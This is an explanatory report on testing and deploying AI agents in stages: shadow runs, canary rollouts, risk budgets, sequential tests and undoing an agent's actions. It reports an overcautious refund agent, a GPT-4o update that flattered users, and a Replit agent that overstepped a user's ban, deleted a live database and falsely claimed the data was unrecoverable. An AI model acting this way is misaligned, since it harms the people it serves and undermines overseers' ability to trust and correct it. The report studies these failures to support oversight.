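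*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results and found the same pattern. Of seven systems, the one that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. A broader safety score predicted closed-loop rankings much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But eight is a small sample, and repeated runs of one system can differ by about five points out of 100.

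One of the eight, SafeDrive, scored best for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed loop, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly makes almost no difference over a four-second recording, but over a whole route a slow car can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving tests on roads under repair, makes the same point about replay, where the recording fixes how far the car gets. An overcautious refund agent would be equally hard to spot in shadow mode, because each extra request for proof looks reasonable in the log and never reaches a customer who might lose patience.

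For software agents, how well offline tests predict live performance also depends on the measure. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that operate phone apps. They compared each model's accuracy on single recorded steps with how often it completed tasks when it controlled the apps itself. Accuracy and completion were more closely related when the recorded test showed each model its own earlier actions and reasoning, as long as those actions matched the recording. In *UI-S1* (2025), a measure of this kind accounted for 93% of the variation in agents' results on interactive tests, while two ordinary offline tests predicted those results poorly. *OpenCUA* (2025) used an offline test that accepts several valid actions at each step, and found a clear relation between its scores and interactive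 results for desktop agents given at most 15 steps per task.

Offline scores can be too high or too low. *GUI-Libra* (2026) explains mathematically why single-step scores can mislead. Under single-step scoring, an agent gets credit only for the recorded action and is tested only in situations that the recorded user reached. It will do worse live than its score suggests if it drifts into unfamiliar situations, and better if it picks different but valid actions or recovers from its mistakes. In *UItron* (2025), the same models consistently scored higher when they could explore the app freely, probably because a single wrong step in the offline test failed the whole task.

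Shadow scores are probably most useful for comparing versions of one agent. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo that found that open-loop error was regularly related to closed-loop failures among models of the same design, but not across different designs. If a new version of the retailer's agent does clearly worse than the last one in shadow mode, it is probably a worse agent. But a score of 95% does not mean that 95% of customers would get the right result.

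### Previewing an action or testing it on a copy

Shadow mode also doesn't test whether the agent's actions are carried out correctly. The agent may choose the right refund, but the call that pays it may fail or run twice. GitHub separates these risks in its guidance for agents that edit software projects.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a way to check the quality of an agent's decisions. The agent does all its work on a real event, but the system replaces each change it tries to make with a preview that shows the full text and other details. Teams can set this separately for each kind of action. The retailer could let the agent write real notes in a customer's file while keeping refunds as previews, although staff would then read those notes and might be influenced by them. All built-in actions support previews. For custom actions, the system only sets a flag, which the team's own code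 has to check. If the retailer's refund function didn't check the flag, it would issue real refunds.

In what GitHub calls *shadow evaluation*, the agent makes real changes to a disposable copy of the project, whereas in the usual shadow mode it doesn't act. GitHub recommends this when a team needs to know whether permissions work, whether simultaneous changes collide, or whether the agent creates duplicates. A preview can't reveal any of these because it doesn't write anything.

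For refunds, the equivalent would be a test version of the payment system that received the agent's calls on live requests. It would show whether two agents working on the same order both refunded it. Customers still wouldn't see the agent's decisions, so the test couldn't show how they would react. GitHub also warns against letting the copy become the new source of truth. The retailer should keep judging the agent by what happened to real orders.

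### What two weeks of shadow mode costs

The retailer runs the agent on all its traffic for 14 days. The agent would make 3,000 decisions, enough for a useful sample, in about seven hours, but weekends and sales bring different requests. Its 140,000 decisions over the 14 days cost $14,000 in computing, on top of what the retailer already pays its staff. Reviewing a random 3,000 of them costs $9,000. If reviewers find no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the severe error rate. At full volume, that rate would mean ten severe errors a day, costing $20,000 a day.

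Running the agent on a random 10% of requests would cut the computing cost to $1,400 and the total cost from $23,000 to $10,400. The bound would still be 0.1%, because it depends on how many decisions people check, not how many the agent makes. But the retailer would see fewer rare cases. Suppose that 2% of requests are for more than $1,000, as in the old records, and that the agent has a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

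| Requests the agent sees | Decisions | Computing | Claims over $1,000 | Chance that the fault never comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140,000 | $14,000 | 2,800 | about 1 in a million |
| A random 10% | 14,000 | $1,400 | 280 | 25% |
| All claims over $1,000 and 10% of the rest | 16,520 | $1,652 | 2,800 | 25% if it affects only smaller claims |

The last option is the best value because the retailer can see a claim's size before running the agent. Running it on all traffic is worth the extra $12,000 or so mainly if automatic checks can find faults that reviewers would never sample, such as refunds larger than the order, or if the retailer needs to know whether the agent can keep up with the full load.

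A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 large claims, which supports an upper bound of 5% on the severe error rate for that group. With 200 large claims a day, the agent could be making ten severe errors a day on them. Reviewing the other 2,740 large claims would cost about $8,200 and, if none had severe errors, lower the bound to 0.11%, or roughly one severe error every five days.

These bounds apply to the agent's decisions in conversations that staff have conducted up to that point, not to the effects of those decisions.

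## Canary: acting on a small share of real cases

During the shadow run, the agent's approvals did not trigger refunds. The retailer now gives the agent 1% of requests, about 100 a day, and pays whatever it approves, while staff decide the rest. For the first time, customers receive the agent's answers and can react to them.

### Which cases the agent gets

The retailer learns most if it chooses the agent's customers at random. Those customers then differ from the staff's customers only by chance, so any gap in complaints or costs that is too large to be chance must come from the agent. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this arrangement for updates to Netflix's streaming apps. One small random group gets the new version, another keeps the old one, and engineers compare the two as the data arrive.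 Comparing the agent's results with last month's would be less reliable for the retailer, because this month may include a sale or a postal strike that last month did not.

Even a fair comparison can be imprecise. Suppose the agent and the staff both make ordinary errors in 1% of cases, and the retailer reviews 1,400 decisions by each. It would find about 14 errors in each group, but chance alone could push the measured error rates 0.7 percentage points apart. A canary of this size would probably reveal an agent with three times the staff's error rate, but not one with 1.3 times.

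Some companies choose the first users instead. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, has new software handle its employees' traffic first, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). The software then handles traffic for a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. Early faults then affect people who can report them quickly or who have less at stake. But the results may apply only to people like them. The retailer's own employees know the returns policy and are unlikely to send their employer false claims, so an agent could do well with them and still be easy for customers to cheat.

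The retailer could also start with low-value cases. If the agent handles only refunds under $50, it can't lose $2,000 on any one of them, as long as the payment system itself enforces the limit. But the results would apply only to small refunds. The retailer can combine the two methods by giving the agent a random share of refunds under $50, which keeps the comparison fair within that group.

### Why a customer should stay with one version

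Whichever cases it picks, the retailer should assign each customer, rather than each request, to either the agent or staff. If it drew lots for every request, a customer whom the agent refused could write again the next day and would almost certainly reach staff. If staff then paid her, the records would show no payment by the agent and a payment by staff, although the agent's refusal caused the second request. Someone making false claims could also keep trying until they reached the more lenient of the two. Drawing lots each time would also expose more customers to the risk, since a customer who made ten requests would have a 10% chance of reaching the agent at least once.

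One simple method is to calculate a number from 0 to 99 from each customer's account number and send everyone with a 0 to the agent. The same account always produces the same number. To raise the share to 5%, the retailer also sends customers with numbers 1 to 4 to the agent, and the first customers stay with it. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a canary for a streaming app that was assigned by device, which suits installed software. A refund customer may write from both a phone and a laptop, so it is better to assign refund cases by account.

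### Customer-support agents at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues report that the bank Nubank starts a new version of its AI support agents on 1–5% of traffic. The team tracks the version's error rate, how often it passes customers to staff, the share of requests it resolves without staff, and how satisfied customers say they are right after the conversation.

The bank launched ten variants of the agent that answers "Where is my card?", each at 1% of traffic, and later raised their shares. Offline scores helped the bank rule out unpromising variants. The original version could only look up help articles or transfer the customer. Later ones could track a delivery and order a replacement card. Self-service rose by 29 percentage points. The satisfaction score rose by 37 points, to 10 points below the score for expert staff.

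Live traffic also exposed a technical problem in an agent that explains the bank's products. Some of its calls to the language model failed, which lowered self-service by 1.5 points.

Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise an agent's satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff. Because the bank scores agents and staff separately, such transfers would leave the agent with the easy conversations and lower the staff's score. The retailer can avoid this by comparing all the customers it assigned to the agent, including those staff ended up helping, with all those it assigned to staff. The bank's headline results cover satisfaction and self-service, so they are weak evidence about how often its agents make expensive mistakes.

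### Setting the group size from a risk budget

Li and colleagues use the loss that the organisation can accept to calculate how many cases the new version should get, instead of starting at the conventional 1%. The organisation chooses in advance a *risk budget*, *B*, which is the total loss it agrees to risk during the rollout, and a tolerance, *δ*, which is the chance it accepts of losing more than *B*.

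Let *R* be the cumulative loss, meaning what the new version's cases cost minus what the same cases would have cost under the old one. Gains count as negative losses. The rollout must satisfy

P(*R* < *B*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The organisation then divides the tolerance among the stages. Stage *t* gets its own tolerance, Δ*ₜ*, which is the accepted chance of breaking the budget in that stage if the rollout has kept within it so far. To keep the whole rollout within *δ*, the stages must satisfy

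(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ*ₜ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

for every stage up to the last. With an overall tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.5%. A tolerance of 5% per stage is much looser, and over two stages it already adds up to 9.75%.

The algorithm chooses each group in four steps:

1. It starts from a belief about the new version's average extra cost per decision, with a measure of how uncertain that belief is.
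2. For a group of *m* decisions, it calculates how likely each total loss would be.
3. It picks the largest *m* for which the chance of exceeding the remaining budget is no more than Δ*ₜ*. It never assigns more than half of the available cases to the new version, and it assigns none if no group is small enough.
4. After the group has run, it subtracts the loss from the budget, updates the belief, and returns to the second step.

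In the full method, a comparison group supplies an estimate of what the old version would have cost. The arithmetic is simpler if the retailer already knows what staff would have cost on each case. Suppose it does, and sets a budget of $5,000 with a 5% tolerance per stage. It expects the agent to cost the same as staff on average, with a standard deviation of $2 for that average, and costs vary from one decision to the next with a standard deviation of $10. The total loss over *m* decisions then has a mean of zero and a variance of

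2²*m*² + 10²*m*

The first term grows with the square of *m* because, if the agent's true average is worse than expected, every decision adds to the loss. The variation between decisions partly cancels out, so the second term grows more slowly. A normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations, so the condition is

1.645 √(4*m*² + 100*m*) ≤ 5,000

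The largest group that satisfies it has about 1,500 decisions.

Suppose those 1,500 decisions cost exactly what staff would have cost. The retailer has then used none of its budget and is much surer of the average. To update the variance of its belief, it adds the reciprocal of the old variance, 1/2², to the evidence from the new decisions, 1,500/10², which gives 15.25. The new variance is 1/15.25, so the standard deviation falls from $2 to about $0.26. With the new standard deviation in the condition, the next group can have about 11,100 decisions.

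Other results in the first group lead to very different second groups:

| Average extra cost in the first 1,500 decisions | Budget left | Largest next group |
|---|---|---|
| $1 saved | $6,500 | half of all cases |
| $0 | $5,000 | about 11,100 |
| $1 lost | $3,500 | about 2,300 |
| $2 lost | $2,000 | about 740 |
| $3 lost | $500 | about 110 |

In the last row, the agent is almost certainly worse than staff, yet the algorithm would still give it 110 more cases because the budget allows them. The algorithm limits the loss, but a person has to decide whether the agent is worth keeping.

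The size of the first group depends heavily on the starting belief. Li and colleagues suggest a large initial uncertainty when there is little evidence. Raising the retailer's initial uncertainty from $2 to $10 would shrink its first group from 1,500 decisions to about 300. Good evidence from the shadow run can therefore justify a larger canary.

An organisation can also hold back part of its budget in the early stages. Li and colleagues simulated a new version that began worse than the old one and then improved, as software often does when developers fix it during a release. Holding back budget sped up the rollout because some was left when the version became good.

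### Where the calculation fails

In simulations with a tolerance of 5%, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. This held for several kinds of outcome, including one with more extreme values than a normal distribution. The algorithm failed to control this risk when the new version got steadily worse from stage to stage, because the algorithm based each group's size on earlier, better results. An agent could get worse in this way if fraudsters were learning to fool it.

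Severe errors are a more serious problem for the retailer. A standard deviation of $10 is about right for ordinary errors, since an $80 loss in 1% of cases gives a standard deviation of about $8. It is far too low for an agent that occasionally loses $2,000. The shadow run did not rule out a severe error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the first 1,500 decisions have a 22% chance of including no severe errors. If their average cost looked normal, the algorithm would allow 11,100 more decisions. These would contain about 11 severe errors on average, at a cost of $22,000, more than four times the whole budget.

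The first group's average would be accurate for its 1,500 decisions but a poor guide to the next 11,100, because the most expensive cases had not come up yet. The retailer therefore has to count severe errors separately and also consider them when limiting the group's size.

The method also assumes that cases are independent and that the results of one group are known before the next begins. Refunds can violate both assumptions, because customers share tricks and a bank may not report a disputed payment for weeks. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, handle delay by giving each user a fixed observation window, such as seven days, and counting the user only after it closes. They developed the method for experiments at the software company Atlassian. With a 30-day window, the retailer would have complete results from a 14-day canary on day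 44. Ho and Thomas point out that separate windows don't make customers independent, because one event can affect everybody at once.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A team running a canary has good reason to check the results constantly, because the sooner it finds a fault, the fewer people the fault affects. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. At the usual 5% threshold, that look has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Each extra look adds another chance, so a team that checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarm has a more than 5% chance of stopping a canary that has no fault.

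Lindon and colleagues measured the effect of repeated testing by simulating 100 comparisons between two identical versions. They checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A *sequential test*, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

Sequential tests achieve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Suppose a team wants to estimate, for every possible waiting time, the share of customers who wait no longer than that. After *n* observations, the margin of error for a single look is

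√(ln(2/*α*) / 2*n*)

where *α* is the accepted risk of error. The sequential method uses a wider margin:

0.85 √((ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*)) / *n*)

where *e* is the constant 2.718. With a probability of at least 1 − *α*, the second margin is valid at every value of *n*, so the team can look whenever it likes. After 1,000 observations with *α* at 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single look. Matching the narrower margin would take about four times as much data. In exchange, the team can stop as soon as a large fault becomes clear.

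At Netflix, the sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay between pressing play and the start of a title. In another release, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped titles from playing. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The retailer can't expect such speed, because its agent makes only 100 decisions a day at 1% of volume, so 1,000 observations would take ten days.

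Netflix compares whole distributions because averages can hide harm. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one produces many more very long waits, and customers with slow connections are the most likely to leave because of those waits. The delay measure also covers only titles that start, so a version that failed to play anything for some customers could look normal. Netflix therefore tracks how often titles start successfully as well. Similarly, a retailer that measured only the time to complete a refund would miss customers who gave up.

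If a team can commit to a schedule for checking results and a final date, it doesn't need such wide margins. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design at Meta. From the fifth day, the method calculates daily how likely the new version is to pass the final test. It recommends launching the version if that probability is high enough and abandoning it if the probability is low enough. Across about 2,000 online experiments, the average length was eight days, 43.1% less than the standard 14.

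Ho and Thomas report a median reduction of 45.5% in sample size at Atlassian. More than three-quarters of the decisions there were to stop because a worthwhile benefit had become unlikely. Both companies were mainly testing whether product changes helped, a different task from looking for rare harm.

Perini and colleagues also warn against counting the same users each day as if they were new. Someone who dislikes a product on Monday will probably dislike it on Tuesday, so the second day adds less evidence than a day of new users would. They correct for this by using an effective number of days. If the results of any two days had a correlation of 0.5, a 14-day test would count as fewer than two independent days.

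A team can undo the protection by continuing to collect data after a version meets the method's criteria for abandonment, because this gives a bad version extra chances to pass by luck.

### Rare, delayed and correlated harms

A valid test can detect only harm that occurs among the canary's cases and shows up before the canary ends. At 1% of volume for 14 days, the retailer's agent would decide 1,400 requests. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, there is an 87% chance that it affects none of the 1,400.

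Delayed harm is easy to miss because the early results look complete. Suppose payment disputes can take 30 days to surface, and the retailer raises the agent's share to 10% at the end of the fortnight. The agent will make another 30,000 decisions before the retailer knows how all of the first 1,400 turned out.

Correlated harm comes from a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in the product list or a trick that spreads among fraudsters. A canary is less likely to reveal such a trick, because most people who try it will reach staff instead of the agent. If 50 people each try it once during the fortnight, there is a 61% chance that none of them is in the agent's 1%. At full volume, all 50 would reach the agent, and any who succeeded could tell others. The canary's fraud rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate after launch, even if its customers are a random sample.

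### A favourable test of the wrong thing

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These results and most of the offline tests were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable results over the testers and launched the new version.

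The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger test would probably not have helped. The update included an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. The small-scale test then used the same kind of rating to evaluate the update. If people tend to reward flattery, collecting more ratings would repeat that bias and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

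The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, so testing each change separately would not have been enough.

A refund agent could pass a canary in the same way. If it approved doubtful claims, customers would rate it highly, complaints would fall, and staff would have fewer disputes to settle. The retailer would discover the problem only by checking whether the customers it paid were entitled to the money. Ratings help find rude or confusing answers, but they are unlikely to reveal undeserved refunds because the customers who receive them have no reason to complain.

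OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when small-scale tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and give direct feedback. Volunteers are a poor sample for estimating how common a problem is, but they can report problems nobody had thought to measure.

### Changes that skip the canary

A canary protects customers only from changes that go through it. On November 18, 2025, much of Cloudflare's network failed, and visitors to many of its customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, with automatic reversal if something went wrong, but the fault came from a data file that didn't go through that process.

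The file lists the characteristics that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit for the software that routes customers' traffic. That software crashed when it read the file. Errors began at 11:28, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were back to normal at 17:06.

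Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. This did not limit the damage, because the query produced a new file every five minutes and the system sent it to the whole network at once. If the query ran on an updated part of the database, every machine got a bad file, and five minutes later every machine might get a good one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the team to suspect an attack.

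On December 5, another configuration change skipped the staged process and caused about 25 minutes of failures for 28% of the applications behind the network. Both changes were part of efforts to keep up with attackers, so there was some reason to move quickly. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, with live monitoring and automatic reversal. The company expects that it would now catch the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. Its software also keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one.

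The retailer's agent depends on similar files, including the returns policy, the product list and the agent's own instructions. If someone edits the policy and every copy of the agent reads the new text immediately, the change reaches all customers untested. An update from the language model's supplier could also reach all customers untested. The retailer should send these changes through a canary too, and keep a faster route for emergencies such as blocking a known fraudster.

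### Two weeks at 1%

The retailer assigns a random 1% of its customers to the agent for 14 days. The agent makes 1,400 live decisions, within the limit of about 1,500 that the risk budget allowed for the first group. Computing costs $140. Staff review every decision, which costs $4,200, and the retailer can spend another $4,200 to review 1,400 staff decisions for comparison.

If reviewers find no severe errors, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate is 3/1,400, or 0.21%. At that rate, the agent would make an average of three severe errors in the fortnight, which would cost $6,000 and exceed the $5,000 budget.

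The bound from the shadow run was tighter, at 0.1%, because reviewers checked 3,000 decisions. But in the canary the agent ran the conversations itself, so the 1,400 decisions include the consequences of its own questions and of any payment that failed or went out twice. Pooling all 4,400 decisions would give a bound of about 0.07%, but that bound would be valid only if the agent's decisions were as reliable in the canary as in the shadow run, which the canary is meant to test.

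The canary provides very little evidence about large claims. If 2% of requests are for more than $1,000, the agent will have decided only about 28 of them, and a clean record on those would still be consistent with a severe error rate of about 10%. Based on this evidence, the retailer could raise the agent's share of small refunds and leave the large claims with staff.

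## Stopping the system and undoing its actions

Before the retailer lets the agent handle more refunds, it needs to know how quickly it could take the work back and how much of any damage it could repair.

Suppose an edit to the agent's instructions leads it to misread the returns policy. Someone has to notice the fault, stop the agent from acting, restore the earlier version and correct the wrong decisions. These four jobs are separate, so a company that can restore an earlier version in seconds may still take days to notice the fault.

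### What a fault costs

The loss from a fault is roughly:

loss = decisions per hour × added error rate × cost per error × hours until the stop + repair costs

At full volume, the agent decides about 417 refunds an hour. If the fault raises the rate of ordinary errors by one percentage point, and each error costs $80, the fault costs $333 an hour, or $2,000 over six hours. At 1% of volume, it costs $20 over the same period.

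Losses start with the first bad decision, which can come before any alarm. Noticing the fault a day sooner would save the retailer $8,000, while cutting the time between alarm and stop from an hour to a minute would save about $330. Noticing is often slow because agents can fail silently, as Huo and colleagues point out.

Finding and correcting wrong decisions can cost more than the errors themselves. In six hours the agent makes 2,500 decisions, of which about 25 are wrong because of the fault, and nobody knows which 25. Checking all 2,500 costs $7,500. If the retailer can tell from the log that the fault affected only the 250 claims for kitchen goods, checking those costs $750. The retailer may decide that a full check isn't worth the money, but some of the errors will be wrongful refusals, and it still owes those customers their refunds.

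The retailer can stop an agent by no longer sending it new requests, but conversations already under way will continue and queued payments will still go out. It can also withdraw the agent's payment credentials, which blocks every payment that hasn't yet reached the payment system but leaves some tasks half done. Whichever switch it uses must be in place before a fault occurs. *The Rollback Is the Product*, a software engineering blog post (paddo, 2026), points out that adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team is trying to avoid. Lonkar also wants someone to have explicit authority to stop a canary. If the night shift has to wake a manager first, the wait costs $333 an hour.

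### Why restoring a version leaves its effects in place

Rollback replaces the faulty configuration with the earlier one. For an agent, this involves more than restoring an old prompt. According to Lonkar, a team may need, among other things, the earlier configuration, the versions of its tools, the settings that route requests to it, and information on whether the old version can read memory in the current format.

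Stopping the agent or restoring an earlier version affects only what the agent does next. If it paid a customer $800 instead of $80, the restored version will pay the next customer correctly, but the first still has the extra $720. The payment is recorded at a bank, and changing the agent's configuration doesn't reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents, distinguishes the agent's own context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly reverse.

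Little research has addressed rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only correct a stored fact, so fewer can undo an action such as a payment or a deletion.

### Which actions can be undone

The retailer can sort the agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them:

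| Class | Example | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an order | Nothing, since nothing changed |
| Reversible | Changing an internal label on a customer's file | Writing back the saved value |
| Compensable | Booking a courier | Cancelling, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing one customer's address to another | Impossible, since the recipient has seen it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action reversible. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The paper also adds a class between compensable and irreversible for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work.

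A mistaken refund moves between these classes. While the payment is still in the retailer's queue, staff can delete it. Once the money has reached the customer, the retailer may need her agreement to get it back, even if the software has a "reverse payment" command.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They classed 62% as read-only and judged 115 of the other 203 irreversible. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. When he disagreed, he usually chose a more severe class. Labelling is difficult partly because the same action can have different consequences in different settings. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved plain-text draft, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor disappeared in all three. The retailer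 therefore has to test its own undo procedures, and should treat unclassified actions as irreversible.

### Ways to make actions easier to undo

Reviewers can use previews like those in GitHub's staged mode to catch mistakes before they take effect, which avoids having to undo them. Checking the previews is practical for 200 large claims a day but probably not for 10,000 refunds.

*Delayed execution* gives people time to catch mistakes without requiring them to approve every action. If the retailer holds each refund for six hours and notices the fault within six hours of the first mistaken refund, it can cancel all the mistaken payments. Customers wait longer, and the delay doesn't help if nobody checks for faults in the meantime. The retailer might hold large refunds for a day and small ones for an hour.

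A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Databases have offered this for decades, and it works well if every change is in one database. But a refund may involve the order database, the payment company and the warehouse, and the retailer's database can't undo a change at the payment company. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system it touches. To abort a task, software would look up the changes made under that identifier and restore an earlier version where a system keeps one, or run a compensating action where it doesn't. How to do this while other agents are changing the same records is an open problem.

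*Backups* help with deleted or overwritten data, provided the agent can't delete them too. The retailer should keep them under an account whose credentials the agent never receives. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik introduced a product that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and configurations. One of its managers told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

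Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a legitimate later edit, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, undoing the agent's work made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but deleted a row that someone had added since. A retailer that restored last night's order database to remove 25 bad decisions would lose today's orders.

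Once an effect has left the retailer's systems, the retailer can only take *compensating actions*, such as asking for money back, cancelling a courier or sending a correction. It has to write the procedures for these actions in advance, and it needs details of the original action, such as the payment reference, to carry them out.

### Tests of agents with an undo function

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design in *GoEX*, software that carries out actions chosen by a language model. They argued that people find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand, so the software should let them undo it. Where it can't, it should restrict what the agent may do to limit the possible damage. In their email example, the software can restore a deleted message if it copied it first, but it can't recall one sent some time ago.

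In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems. Before trying a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and scores the result by counting alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse than before, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The system blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

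The full system solved nine of 13 simulated failures. It solved two when allowed only one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from undoing each failed attempt before trying again. The test was small, though, and the design lets only one agent make changes at a time. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when outside systems are involved.

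*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of the methods above. Its software holds back changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, until it is safe to make them permanent. It lets other actions go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails, but requires explicit approval for irreversible ones. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in web, desktop and customer-service tasks. Agents using the software completed 37–57% of tasks, compared with 0–7% with two versions that lacked its full protection.

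Those two versions also had no retry, which probably explains much of the gap. A simpler method that restored a snapshot and tried again did about as well as the full software. The test was deliberately harsh, since real failure rates are usually 1–10%. The prototype also runs as a single process and keeps its record of completed actions in memory, so a crash can erase the record it needs to avoid repeating them.

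A different approach takes the undo decision away from the agent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call and pairs each action with its opposite, such as booking a flight and cancelling it. If a task fails and neither retries nor alternatives help, the software runs the opposites of the logged actions in reverse order. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The software cleaned up the first two bookings in two of three runs, but failed in all three runs with a more capable language model.

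Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that cleanup isn't yet dependable. The software normally used a language model to identify the opposite of each action, but developers can avoid the risk of the model choosing the wrong one by specifying the pairs themselves. More worryingly, if the software finds no opposite for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. For refunds, the rule in STRATUS is safer, because it bars the agent from taking an action alone if there is no known way to undo it.

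### Half-finished tasks and stored memory

When the retailer stops the agent, some tasks will be incomplete. For example, the agent may have paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded. Staff who take over may then see an open request and pay it again. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same problem after a crash, when a restarted agent can't distinguish partial effects from finished work.

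A unique number for each refund prevents the double payment, as long as the payment system rejects any number it has already processed. The retailer also has to decide what to do with each open task. It can let the agent finish the task if it's harmless, give it to staff with the log, or reverse what the agent has done so far. Reversal isn't always best. For example, if the agent has correctly paid a customer and only the label on her order is missing, someone should add the label.

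Stored memory can reintroduce a fault after the earlier version is restored. Suppose the faulty agent saved a note that kettles never need proof of damage. The retailer restores the old prompt, but the old version reads the note and makes the same mistake. *ChronoMem* (2026) addresses this by saving a complete copy of an agent's long-term memory at every change, so a user can restore any earlier copy. It doesn't try to undo effects outside the memory.

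Restoring only the memory creates the opposite problem. If the agent paid a customer on Tuesday and the retailer restores Monday's memory, the agent no longer has a record of the payment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use next time. The retailer can't restore the bank's systems to an earlier state, so it should keep the list of payments outside the agent's memory and make the agent check it before every refund.

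### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which makes tools for writing and hosting software. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

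Lemkin had stated his ban only in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. He found the loss himself, and the agent confirmed it when he asked. It also told him the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore a project from backup, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Separating the databases is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the backup, he might have lost data that was still there, so a team should never rely on the agent that caused the damage to determine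 what can be recovered.

An empty database is at least easy to notice. Twenty-five wrong refunds among 2,500 are not, and no single backup contains the money.

### Three ways to retreat

Operators can roll back a candidate without abandoning it. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes between removing it immediately, returning it to testing or shadow mode, and restricting it to lower-risk settings.

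Immediate removal is appropriate when a fault is severe or nobody understands it yet. If the agent has paid one large fraudulent claim and the team can't explain why, they should revoke its access to payments before investigating.

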